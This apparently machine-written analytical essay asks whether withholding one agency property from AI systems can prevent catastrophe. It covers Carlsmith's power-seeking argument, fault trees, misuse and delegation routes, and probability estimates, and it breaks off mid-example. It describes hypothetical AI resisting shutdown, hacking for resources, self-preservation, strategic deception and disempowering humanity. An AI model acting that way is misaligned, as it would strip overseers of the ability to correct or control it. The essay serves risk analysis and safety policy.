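# Whether withholding one agency property can prevent an AI catastrophe

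## Conjunctive arguments for AI catastrophe and the proposal to withhold one property

In several well-known arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, the danger comes from a system that combines high capability, planning toward goals, and enough understanding of the world to see what power would do for it. An argument in which catastrophe follows from several conditions holding together is a conjunctive risk model. Such a model suggests removing one condition as a precaution, much as a cook can put out a pan fire by covering it to cut off the oxygen, without removing the hot oil. Developers might build very capable AI but leave out one of the features that help make a system an agent, such as planning, goal-directedness, autonomy or strategic awareness. These features are agency properties, and withholding one means deliberately building or deploying AI without it,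 or with very little of it.

A modern AI system has more than one part, so developers have more than one place to leave a property out. The central part is a model, usually a neural network whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the network's score on some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Developers often add a scaffold around the model, which is software that gives it loops, memory, tools or other models to work with. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a very simple scaffold that lets two copies of a model converse, or has one check the other's work. The system as a whole can therefore have a property that the model lacks.

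### Carlsmith's six premises and three properties

The fullest statement of a conjunctive argument comes from the philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His argument has six premises, all about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems: systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
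2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so and still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways (causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them) because of problems with their objectives.
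5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, and Carlsmith estimated the probability that all of them are true at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. The premises all concern APS systems, so the argument doesn't apply to a world without such systems. The definitions of the three APS properties therefore matter a good deal.

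A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Advanced capability requires less than superintelligence, and a group of smaller systems can meet the definition if together they more or less fully automate the tasks.

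Agentic planning means making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. The central example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. For Carlsmith, a system counts, whatever algorithm it uses, if it fits this pattern closely enough that an observer can predict its behavior by assuming that it plans this way. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, meets this standard, but thermostats and forest fires do not. The objectives need not be long-term, and the system need not plan all the time or have any particular means of acting on the world, so even a program that only answers questions can count.

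Producing a plan counts as agentic planning only if the system does so to promote some objective of its own. A language model like OpenAI's GPT-3 may well produce a plan when prompted with an opening line that announces an excellent business plan, but it has not engaged in agentic planning unless it chose that text to promote such an objective.

Strategic awareness also requires the planner's model of the world to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Roughly, a system passes this test if it could describe about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and if it uses the same knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo fails because it models only the Go board. A model like GPT-3 might have the knowledge and still fail because it doesn't use it to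 plan. Carlsmith adds that strategic awareness comes in degrees, so a developer could withhold only part of it.

### Why strategic planners have a reason to seek power

The combination of planning and strategic awareness worries Carlsmith because it gives a system an instrumental reason to seek power, meaning that power is useful for achieving something else. An agentic planner ranks plans by how well they serve its objective. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any objective, so plans that secure them will often rank above plans that do not. A strategically aware planner can find such plans and will tend to prefer them, unless something in its objectives counts against doing so. A planner that models only a Go board cannot find them, and a system that models money and off-switches in detail but does not choose its outputs for their results has no use for such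 plans.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Because of a fault in its objectives, the system sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, leaving town B without power. This is harmful, but engineers can fix it. The situation looks much worse if the system hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists when the engineers try to take it off the grid. The engineers would then be dealing with an opponent, perhaps one more capable than they are.

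In one experiment, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek, rewarding them only for staying hidden or for spotting the other team. The hiders learned to grab blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith is unsure how much planning to credit these agents with, and they had no strategic awareness, so the experiment shows little more than that controlling resources can increase reward in training.

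In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that power can be useful to a system without the system going to any length to get it. He agrees that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. For the argument to reach catastrophe, a wide range of AI systems must pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the leading informal arguments nor the leading mathematical theorems establish this. He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused on moral grounds. This seems to me weak evidence at best, because what a chatbot answers in conversation is a poor guide to what an agent would choose in the middle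 of a task.

In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes part of this. He writes that some of his earlier work was too vague about instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for a very wide range of goals. Whether a system tries to seize power depends on its motivations as a whole: how much it wants what power would let it achieve, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get power, how likely it is to fail, and how good its best alternative is. He gives the example of an employee who has a 50% chance of successfully stealing $10 million but might still prefer to keep her job.

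If Thorstad is right, the full combination of properties is less dangerous than Carlsmith fears, and leaving one out improves safety correspondingly less. The precaution still has appeal because, if nobody builds a strategically aware planner, nobody has to work out what goals it would have or make sure they are the right ones.

### Other lists of dangerous properties

Carlsmith sets aside the question of what to do about the risk in his 2021 report but addresses it in a later essay, where he divides the conditions for dangerous power-seeking more finely. For example, he adds that the system must stick to its plans and must care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be worth acquiring. He describes each condition as a possible place to intervene, though he thinks existing AI agents already satisfy many of them.

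The machine-learning researchers Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) draw this inference explicitly in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome, they write, has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal, such as a chess program's preference for winning. They hold that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so eliminating any one would mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk". Their own design for a non-agentic system, Scientist AI, still restricts two of the three, because they argue that agency is not all-or-nothing and that safety requires redundancy.

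Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of tasks) and high intelligence (competence at those tasks). He proposes that developers build tools that lack at least one of these, and warns that systems with two carry more risk than systems with one.

An older and shorter list appears in Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an undated page from a website about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. It pairs big-picture strategic awareness, a concept that Carlsmith credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, with cross-domain consequentialism, which means choosing actions for their expected consequences across many fields of knowledge at once. Arbital suggests that a system might start to resist being switched off once it has both properties, but such resistance is far short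 of a catastrophe.

The last column of the table applies each list to AlphaGo.

| List | Properties | What the combination marks | What AlphaGo lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Advanced capability, agentic planning, strategic awareness | Systems whose power-seeking could disempower humanity | Strategic awareness, and skill at tasks that bring power |
| Bengio and colleagues | Intelligence, affordances, goal-directedness | Loss of human control | Broad knowledge and wide affordances |
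| Aguirre | Autonomy, generality, intelligence | The zone of greatest power and risk | Autonomy and generality |
| Arbital | Big-picture strategic awareness, cross-domain consequentialism | Resistance to an off-switch | Both |

A government that decided to "remove one property" would get a different policy from each row. For example, removing autonomy could mean removing planning and self-awareness, which Aguirre counts among the abilities autonomy requires, or it could mean only that a person must approve every step. An APS system can meet that approval requirement without being changed, because Carlsmith's definition covers systems that only answer questions, and the person giving approval might be reading the proposals of a capable strategic planner.

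Generality raises a similar problem. A system that does one kind of work is narrow by Aguirre's standard, but Carlsmith requires only superhuman performance on some set of tasks, and hacking alone might be enough. Carlsmith and Arbital list strategic awareness separately, and a developer could try to withhold it by limiting what a model learns about the world. Bengio and colleagues have no corresponding pillar. They treat the related idea of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as arising from all three pillars together.

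### The argument for withholding

Whichever list one starts from, the case for the strategy has the same form:

1. Catastrophe requires all the properties on the list.
2. Developers can withhold at least one of them.
3. The property stays withheld.
4. Withholding it does not raise the risk of catastrophe by another path.

Therefore, withholding the property prevents the catastrophe.

The argument depends on these four premises. Read strictly, premise 1 would leave no other path for premise 4 to rule out. But Carlsmith and Bengio and colleagues claim less than that. Carlsmith presents his argument as one version of the worry about AI among others, and Bengio and colleagues write of "most" categories of risk. Each list describes one causal path to catastrophe, and other paths may have other conditions, so withholding one property might block one path but not the others.

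Premise 2 is partly an engineering question. Aguirre, who favors the strategy, admits in a footnote that trying hard to increase any one of his three properties tends to increase the other two, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

Premise 3 fails if the property comes back (reacquisition). It may return in the same model through fine-tuning, in a larger system through a scaffold, or in the product of a competitor who never agreed to leave it out. Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic design and describe how a user could make it agentic by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, having other software carry out the answers, and feeding the results back in.

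As for premise 4, Aguirre sees a hazard in the powerful, obedient tools he wants developers to build instead of agents, much as carbon dioxide used to put out a fire can suffocate anyone still in the room. Today a person who wants a new chemical weapon has to find and persuade a team of chemists to make it. A capable, obedient tool could replace that team, even if it had no goals of its own.

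## What the argument's premises license: necessary and sufficient conditions

The case for withholding a property assumes that catastrophe requires every property on the list. A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the outcome must happen once the condition holds. Oxygen is necessary for a kitchen fire but not sufficient, since a kitchen can contain oxygen without catching fire. If planning is necessary for catastrophe, then removing planning prevents catastrophe, whether or not planning, capability and strategic awareness are together sufficient to cause one.

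Arguments for AI catastrophe are mostly meant to show that a certain kind of system would be dangerous, which is closer to a claim of sufficiency than of necessity. Carlsmith doesn't claim sufficiency, though, because his later premises add conditions, such as faulty objectives.

### Blocking an argument and blocking an outcome

In a simplified version of the argument, advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness together lead to catastrophe. If developers agree to build only systems without agentic planning, it doesn't follow from this premise that catastrophe will not happen. Concluding that it won't is denying the antecedent, the mistake of inferring "not Y" from "if X, then Y" and "not X". For example, a man who falls off his roof will hurt himself, but staying off the roof doesn't guarantee his safety, because he can still fall down the stairs. To rule out catastrophe,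 the developers need a different premise, that catastrophe happens only if systems have agentic planning.

Removing P blocks the argument, which gives no reason to expect catastrophe in a world without APS systems. But blocking the argument is not a reason to expect that catastrophe won't happen, because it could have other causes.

Two of Carlsmith's remarks could look like support for "C only if P". In the first, he says he chose planning and strategic awareness to pick out the "goal-oriented cognition required for arguments" about the usefulness of power to apply to a system's behavior. In that sentence, the properties are requirements for an argument to apply. If a system makes no plans, nobody can predict that it will seek power on the grounds that power would help its plans, but it might still do great harm for some other reason.

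He allows that even power-seeking might not require P. In one footnote he mentions AI agents that value power for its own sake, a case he sets aside. In another he says someone might predict power-seeking from how trained systems generalize to new situations, relying less on planning and objectives. He thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on planning, so his preferred argument requires P, and power-seeking in general probably does too.

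The second remark concerns only the threshold for advanced capability. Carlsmith says in a footnote that he is erring on the side of "necessary" rather than "sufficient" for riskiness, meaning that he would rather set a low bar that includes some harmless systems than a high one that misses some dangerous ones. He has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists. The footnote does not cover planning or strategic awareness, so it gives no reason to withhold either. If it supports withholding any property, it is capability, the one developers most want to keep.

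### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

Philosophers and epidemiologists have worked out how to reason about a cause that belongs to only one of several possible routes to an effect. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) uses as its main example a house fire that experts conclude was caused by a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. Together with those conditions, the short circuit was sufficient, and without it they would not have started a fire.

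Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. More formally, a factor F is an INUS condition of an outcome if the outcome occurs exactly when

(F and X) or Y

is true, where X stands for the other conditions that F needs, Y stands for every other sufficient set of conditions, and neither F nor X is sufficient alone. Rewiring the house removes F. It does nothing about the oil stove, which is in Y.

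He adds two qualifications that matter for withholding. F may be replaceable, because another factor might combine with the same X to produce the same result. F may also be part of Y, and if it is part of every sufficient set, it is necessary. In one of his examples, a cricket team's wicket-keeper, also a good batsman, is injured during a match. He cannot bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a catch that the wicket-keeper would have taken. Either misfortune would have lost the match on its own, so the team would still have lost with a better substitute fielder, but not if the injury had been prevented.

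Epidemiologists use a similar model. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces a disease, and call each member of the set a component cause. They draw each set as a pie, with the components as slices. A component can appear in one pie or many. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that the tuberculosis bacterium appears in every pie for tuberculosis but never makes up a whole pie by itself.

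This model gives supporters of withholding some encouragement. Rothman and Greenland point out that most known causes of disease are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that blocking one can still prevent a great deal of disease. They give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years:

| | Does not drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
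| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

If these differences are causal, then among people who do both, smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases (75%) and alcohol for 8 of every 12 (67%). The percentages add up to more than 100% because some cases need both causes, so removing either one would prevent them. Similarly, if a route to catastrophe needs A, P and S, removing any one of them closes that route. But 3 of the 12 cases would remain if the drinkers had never smoked, because cancer has other causes.

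Rothman and Greenland also show that a cause's apparent strength depends on how common its partner causes are. Certain strains of fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, while a farmer who keeps only a susceptible strain and varies the feed will think it comes from the diet. Likewise, the benefit of withholding planning from an AI system depends on who else can do the planning. It could be large if only a few careful people can use the system, and much smaller if anyone can.

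### A fault tree with two routes

Safety engineers use fault trees for the same problem, breaking down a system's failure into combinations of smaller failures. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) describes a canal lock in Utrecht where an underwater camera shows migrating fish waiting to pass. Members of the public can watch online and ring a virtual doorbell, or the lock operator can watch the camera feed directly. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act.

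A minimal cut set is a smallest set of events that together cause the failure. The lock has two minimal cut sets, {electricity fails} and {public fails, operator fails}. A person who wants to prevent the failure needs the minimal path sets instead. *BFL* (2022), a paper on a logic for fault trees, defines a minimal path set as a smallest set of events whose absence guarantees that the system keeps working. Preventing the electricity failure and either of the other two failures keeps the lock working, so its minimal path sets are {electricity fails, public fails} and {electricity fails, operator fails}.

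The same method applies to withholding. Let H stand for a human who supplies the planning and strategic awareness that an AI system lacks, and suppose that there are two routes to catastrophe:

C = (A and P and S) or (A and H)

The minimal cut sets are {A, P, S} and {A, H}. To find the minimal path sets, rewrite the formula as

C = A and (P or H) and (S or H)

Catastrophe now requires all three parts to be true, so making any one of them false prevents it. The minimal path sets are therefore {A}, {P, H} and {S, H}. Withholding planning (P) alone does not prevent catastrophe, because {P} is not one of these sets.

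| What is removed | Route through an AI planner | Route through a human planner |
|---|---|---|
| P | Closed | Open |
| S | Closed | Open |
| H | Open | Closed |
| P and H | Closed | Closed |
| S and H | Closed | Closed |
| A | Closed | Closed |

In this model, P, S and H are INUS conditions, but none of them is necessary. A is the only necessary condition because, like the wicket-keeper's injury, it belongs to both routes.

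The formula is simplified. Neither an APS system nor a capable system in the hands of a schemer guarantees catastrophe, and real properties come in degrees. The method is also only as reliable as its list of routes. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg et al., 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warns that decisions based on a grossly wrong model of a system will be wrong too.

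### Catastrophe through human misuse

Suppose an intelligence agency has a model that is better than any human team at finding software flaws, writing propaganda and assessing military options, but that acts only when asked. The agency's officers, who want power, choose which governments to infiltrate, when to hide and how to respond if discovered, and they use the model's skill to carry out their plan. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is a small-scale precedent because it served its makers' objectives without having any of its own.

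Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use different factors for autonomous misalignment and misuse in their conceptual model of risk. Their expression for autonomous misalignment includes capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence, the degree of misalignment and the weakness of safeguards. Their expression for misuse keeps only capability, access and weak safeguards, and adds the severity of the misuse. They reason that a system can amplify what a person can do without acting much on its own. They note that a factor missing from the simplified expression may still matter.

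A defender of the conjunctive argument could reply that the agency and its model together have all three APS properties, so the dangerous combination has formed. Whether that is right depends on where the system's boundary lies. Vesely and colleagues call setting this boundary perhaps the most vital decision in defining a system. In their example, if a telephone's bell is too quiet, the relevant system is more or less the telephone itself, but if there is static on the line, the system extends well beyond the telephone. Carlsmith draws his boundary around the AI, and counts agents made up largely of people, such as nations and corporations, as human.

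Anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe has to count the user as part of the system. Catastrophe may then require all three properties somewhere in that system, but a developer can't withhold planning from it, because the user can already plan. Software can sometimes take the user's place.

Another fair objection is that people misusing dangerous technology is an old problem, and societies have some practice with it. Conspirators have to communicate, buy things and trust each other, which gives the police something to find, and one person can direct only a limited number of systems at once. A misaligned planner might have none of these weaknesses. But anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them far more cheaply than a state can build a second nuclear arsenal, and the same model might help with hacking, weapons and propaganda.

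Progress on alignment would not necessarily solve the problem. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. A model perfectly aligned to a would-be dictator would be very useful for establishing a dictatorship. They also note that developers can train a model to refuse such users. This doesn't help, however, if the would-be dictator is the developer or has stolen the model.

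The hardest question about this route may be whether it ends in an existential catastrophe or in a terrible but temporary tyranny. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity permanently losing both meaningful influence over the course of civilization and any realistic way to regain it. They leave open how people must share that influence, so it is unclear whether rule by a small group would count. If it does, someone still has to explain why human rulers, who quarrel and die, would never lose power.

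### Loss of control through delegation

A third route to catastrophe, passive loss of control, requires no scheming by an AI system or a person. Uuk and colleagues take the distinction between active and passive loss of control from the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing the same, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for people to oversee in practice.

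Imagine that banks let a model decide who gets loans, hospitals let another decide who gets treated first, and ministries adopt whatever budget a third one drafts. None of these models needs an objective of its own. The loan model might only predict defaults. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that each handover could be reasonable while together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change the rules. Officials might still sign every document but have no real influence over the contents.

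This route can be added to the formula. Let B stand for AI that is good enough for institutions to rely on, and D for a dependence that people cannot undo:

C = (A and P and S) or (A and H) or (B and D)

B may be much easier to meet than A, since a system can be cheaper than a department of clerks without beating the best human experts. Removing A therefore no longer guarantees safety unless someone also removes B or D. A was the only necessary condition in the two-route model, but it is now another INUS condition.

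The route depends mostly on D, which is its least well supported part. People routinely delegate decisions and keep the power to change their minds. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that permanence needs its own evidence, and that a failure to recover by a particular date does not establish it. They describe a chain of possible steps but give no data showing that societies tend to follow it. If none of the systems resists, something else must permanently prevent people from taking the decisions back, such as the disappearance of everyone who knows how to make them.

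### Necessary for which route?

Two papers from October 2026 seem to disagree about whether catastrophe has necessary conditions. Uuk and colleagues surveyed published accounts of how AI might escape control, including those of Carlsmith and Aguirre, and drew eight properties from them:

- agency
- autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself
- goal misgeneralization: pursuing an unintended goal that gave good results in training
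- persuasion
- reward hacking: exploiting a reward that fails to match what the designer wanted
- self-preservation
- situational awareness
- strategic deception

They describe the eight properties as necessary contributors to loss of control, but say that nobody knows whether all eight together would be sufficient. This uncertainty is no problem for withholding, because if even one of the eight is truly necessary, withholding it is enough to prevent loss of control.

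Uuk and colleagues then graded the evidence for each property in 19 empirical studies. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" mark made a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, they rated the property plausible or implausible depending on the direction of the results, weakly so if most marks were cautionary and highly so if most were good.

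Six properties were rated weakly plausible. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the evidence conflicted, and situational awareness was rated weakly implausible. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the property. The studies cover only models up to mid-2025, so the result for situational awareness is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

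The overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible", which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "necessary". If loss of control required all eight properties, the case for it could be no stronger than the case for the least plausible property. Uuk and colleagues avoid this difficulty by summarizing the grades without combining them, because there is no validated model of how the properties combine.

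Some of the eight also look more like alternatives than joint requirements. Reward hacking starts from a badly specified reward, whereas goal misgeneralization can happen even when the specification is correct. Either could leave a system with objectives nobody intended. A developer who eliminated reward hacking, believing it was necessary for catastrophe, might still end up with a misaligned system.

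Sienicki and Sienicki take the opposite view. They write that their five dimensions (capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence) are "not a checklist" that every catastrophic pathway must satisfy. They also object to measuring risk by multiplying the factors. A single zero makes the product zero, so anyone who multiplies assumes that every factor is necessary. That may be true of a particular pathway, but someone has to show it for that pathway.

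Their first counterexample is that one action can have lasting effects even if the system then stops running, so persistence is not always necessary. Their second is that people can act on what a system tells them, so a system without direct access to tools can still affect the world. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make an intelligent system safe by removing its affordances, the actions open to it.

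The two papers mostly address different questions. Uuk and colleagues limit their study to unintended, active loss of control by power-seeking AI. They exclude passive loss of control and acknowledge that an AI could escape control without seeking power. The properties they list are therefore necessary for at most one route to catastrophe, while Sienicki and Sienicki deny that any single list fits all routes. The premise that catastrophe requires every property on the list is defensible only if it is limited to catastrophe by the power-seeking route. Under that narrower premise, withholding one property closes the power-seeking route and leaves the others unchanged.

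### Why closing one route might still remove much of the risk

Closing that one route could greatly reduce the risk if it is by far the most dangerous. Carlsmith thinks it is, at least among the ways unintended AI behavior could lead to existential catastrophe. A system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, but only as much as the power it already has allows, and it won't fight to keep that power when people step in. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it became existential.

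He compares such harm to a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. Radioactive contamination is difficult to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to outsmart the people cleaning it up. In a footnote he concedes that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI, though they lack its agency and intelligence. Both can be very hard to contain even though neither makes plans.

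The argument works best for accidents. If a model without goals gives a power company bad advice, engineers can investigate, switch it off and repair the damage. In such cases, withholding planning keeps the model from opposing them, as the argument's supporters hope.

It works less well for misuse, because the user intends the behavior. The model won't resist correction, but the user may hide the model, move it to another country or defend it with force, possibly on the model's own strategic advice. Investigators would face human opponents with human weaknesses. That is a more familiar problem than a rogue superhuman planner, but not necessarily an easy one.

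The main difficulty with delegation is noticing the problem. The loan model and the triage model may be working as their owners want, so there is no malfunction to detect. Correction is possible in principle because nothing resists it, but it becomes harder as institutions forget how to do the work themselves.

The remaining risk depends on how likely these other routes are, and withholding a property can change their likelihood. When engineers change a design after a safety analysis, Vesely and colleagues advise them to analyze the new design separately, because it is a different system. If a company withheld planning from its models, decided that they were now safe, and stopped checking who was using them, it would close one route but make misuse more likely.

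## How far the probability of catastrophe falls

Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of his six premises, so a reader can lower one and recalculate the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. His figures are guesses, but recalculating shows which assumptions about withholding a property matter most.

### Two sets of estimates

Carlsmith made his estimates in 2021. In 2023 the firm Good Judgment asked a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, about the same premises. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. All the figures are for the period up to 2070.

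| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed ones seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5% |
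| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The premises are conditional, so the 80% for premise 2 is Carlsmith's probability that strong incentives exist if APS systems are possible. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid even when the premises depend on one another. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) restates the premises as unconditional claims. That makes the argument easier to read, but multiplying unconditional probabilities would be valid only if the premises were independent, and they plainly aren't.

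Carlsmith's estimates are rough. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in a note but did not revise the six premise probabilities. At least one of them now looks too low, since Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already satisfy many of the conditions for dangerous power-seeking. Raising the probability of premise 1 to 100% would increase the product from 5.1% to 7.9%. But the risk would rise by the same factor with and without withholding, so withholding would still remove the same proportion of it.

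Some recent estimates are much higher. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). His estimate isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because it covers a shorter period and isn't based on the six premises.

The superforecasters' answers suggest that multiplying the probabilities of separate premises can be unreliable. Their median estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate that all six are true was 1%. Carlsmith suggests that such a gap can arise when people don't fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are.

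### Lowering premise 2 or premise 4

Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables, and the only tables anyone can build efficiently are flammable, then there are incentives to build them, even if buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. The way to lower the probability of premise 2 is therefore to build a non-agentic system that does the same work as an agent, the equivalent of a fire-resistant table that is just as good. Carlsmith gave premise 2 a 20% chance of being false mostly because this might happen anyway, with collections of specialized systems doing most of the tasks that seem to need a strategic planner.

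If agents remain more useful, developers will still have incentives to deploy them and will have to resist those incentives. Doing so lowers the probability of premise 4, which concerns systems that somebody has deployed. Carlsmith was pessimistic about this because he expected the less responsible developers to deploy APS systems despite the risk, which would put pressure on everyone else.

Cutting any one premise by three quarters cuts the product by three quarters. Suppose, with an invented number, that a good non-agentic alternative lowers premise 2 from 80% to 20%. If nothing else changes, the probability of catastrophe is

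0.65 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.013, or 1.3%.

Developers who simply refused to deploy APS systems could achieve the same result by lowering premise 4 from 65% to about 16%.

Other probabilities would likely change too. If a safe alternative is available, the developers who still build strategic planners will tend to be the ones who worry least about safety. They may be attracted to an unsafe system that a careful company would reject, test it less, and react more slowly when it misbehaves. Suppose the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 therefore rise to 60%, 80% and 50%, which are also invented numbers. The probability of catastrophe is then 3.0%, so withholding removes 42% of the original risk instead of 75%.

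Withholding the property could even leave the probability of catastrophe unchanged. If premise 2 falls to a quarter of its old value, the reduction is cancelled once premises 3 to 5 are jointly four times as likely as before. On Carlsmith's figures, those three multiply to about 10%, so they would have to reach 42%, a large increase. The superforecasters' figures leave more room for an offsetting rise because they start so low. Cutting their premise 2 from 90% to 20% would barely lower the probability of catastrophe if premise 5 rose from 5% to 20%.

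Misuse, delegation and the other routes to catastrophe need a separate term in the calculation. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises, such as when somebody deploys a system by accident. He leaves out AI that empowers the wrong people, and misalignment without power-seeking. The table below uses an invented 2% for all these routes together, and 4% for a world in which obedient, capable tools have made misuse more common.

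| Case | Power-seeking route | Other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No withholding | 5.1% | 2% | 7.1% |
| Premise 2 falls, nothing else changes | 1.3% | 2% | 3.3% |
| Premise 2 falls, premises 3 to 5 rise | 3.0% | 2% | 5.0% |
| The same, and misuse grows | 3.0% | 4% | 7.0% |

In the last row, withholding the property changes where the risk comes from but hardly reduces it. A critic could reach this result too easily by listing more and more ways for things to go wrong. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* discusses this kind of error. Someone who lists enough routes to an event and slightly overestimates the probability of each can make almost any event look probable, just as someone who splits an event into enough required steps can make it look improbable.

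### Learning that incentives are weak and making them weak

The difference between 1.3% and 3.0% comes from the distinction statisticians draw between conditioning and intervening. Conditioning on a fact means learning that it is true and updating everything else accordingly, while intervening means making it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives the example of a fall in air pressure that lowers the mercury in a barometer and shortly afterwards brings a storm. Seeing the mercury fall is a reason to expect a storm, but draining mercury out of the barometer won't cause one. In symbols, P(storm | low mercury) is high, while P(storm | do(low mercury)) is no higher than usual.

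Carlsmith's numbers are of the first kind. In an appendix he gives a shorter version of the argument in which premise 3 doesn't assume strong incentives, and he lowers its probability from 40% to 35%. The two figures together imply a probability for worlds where incentives are weak. If x is that probability, then

0.35 = (0.80 × 0.40) + (0.20 × x),

so x is 0.15. Carlsmith's rounding makes this imprecise, but the direction is clear. His reason is that a misaligned system has more trouble looking attractive when nobody much wants an APS system in the first place.

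The 15% is consistent with the invented rise to 60% because the two numbers describe different situations. If Carlsmith learned that incentives were weak, the likely explanation would be that strategic planners had turned out not to be very useful, which would be reassuring about every later step. A campaign that persuades most companies to hold back does not make planners any less useful, so the remaining developers want them as much as ever. The 15% therefore should not be used to predict the effect of such a campaign.

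Even at face value, the 15% reduces the benefit of withholding. The 1.3% figure covers only the worlds in which premise 2 is true, as if weak incentives removed all the danger. But Carlsmith points out that someone might still build an APS system out of scientific curiosity. If withholding raises the probability of weak incentives from 20% to 80%, the overall probability of premise 3 falls from 35% to 20%, which is (0.20 × 0.40) + (0.80 × 0.15). The probability of catastrophe then falls by 43%, if the later steps are equally likely whether incentives are strong or weak.

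Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a more exact definition of an intervention. A causal model has an equation for each variable, and an intervention replaces the equation for one variable while leaving the other equations alone. Its example is a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

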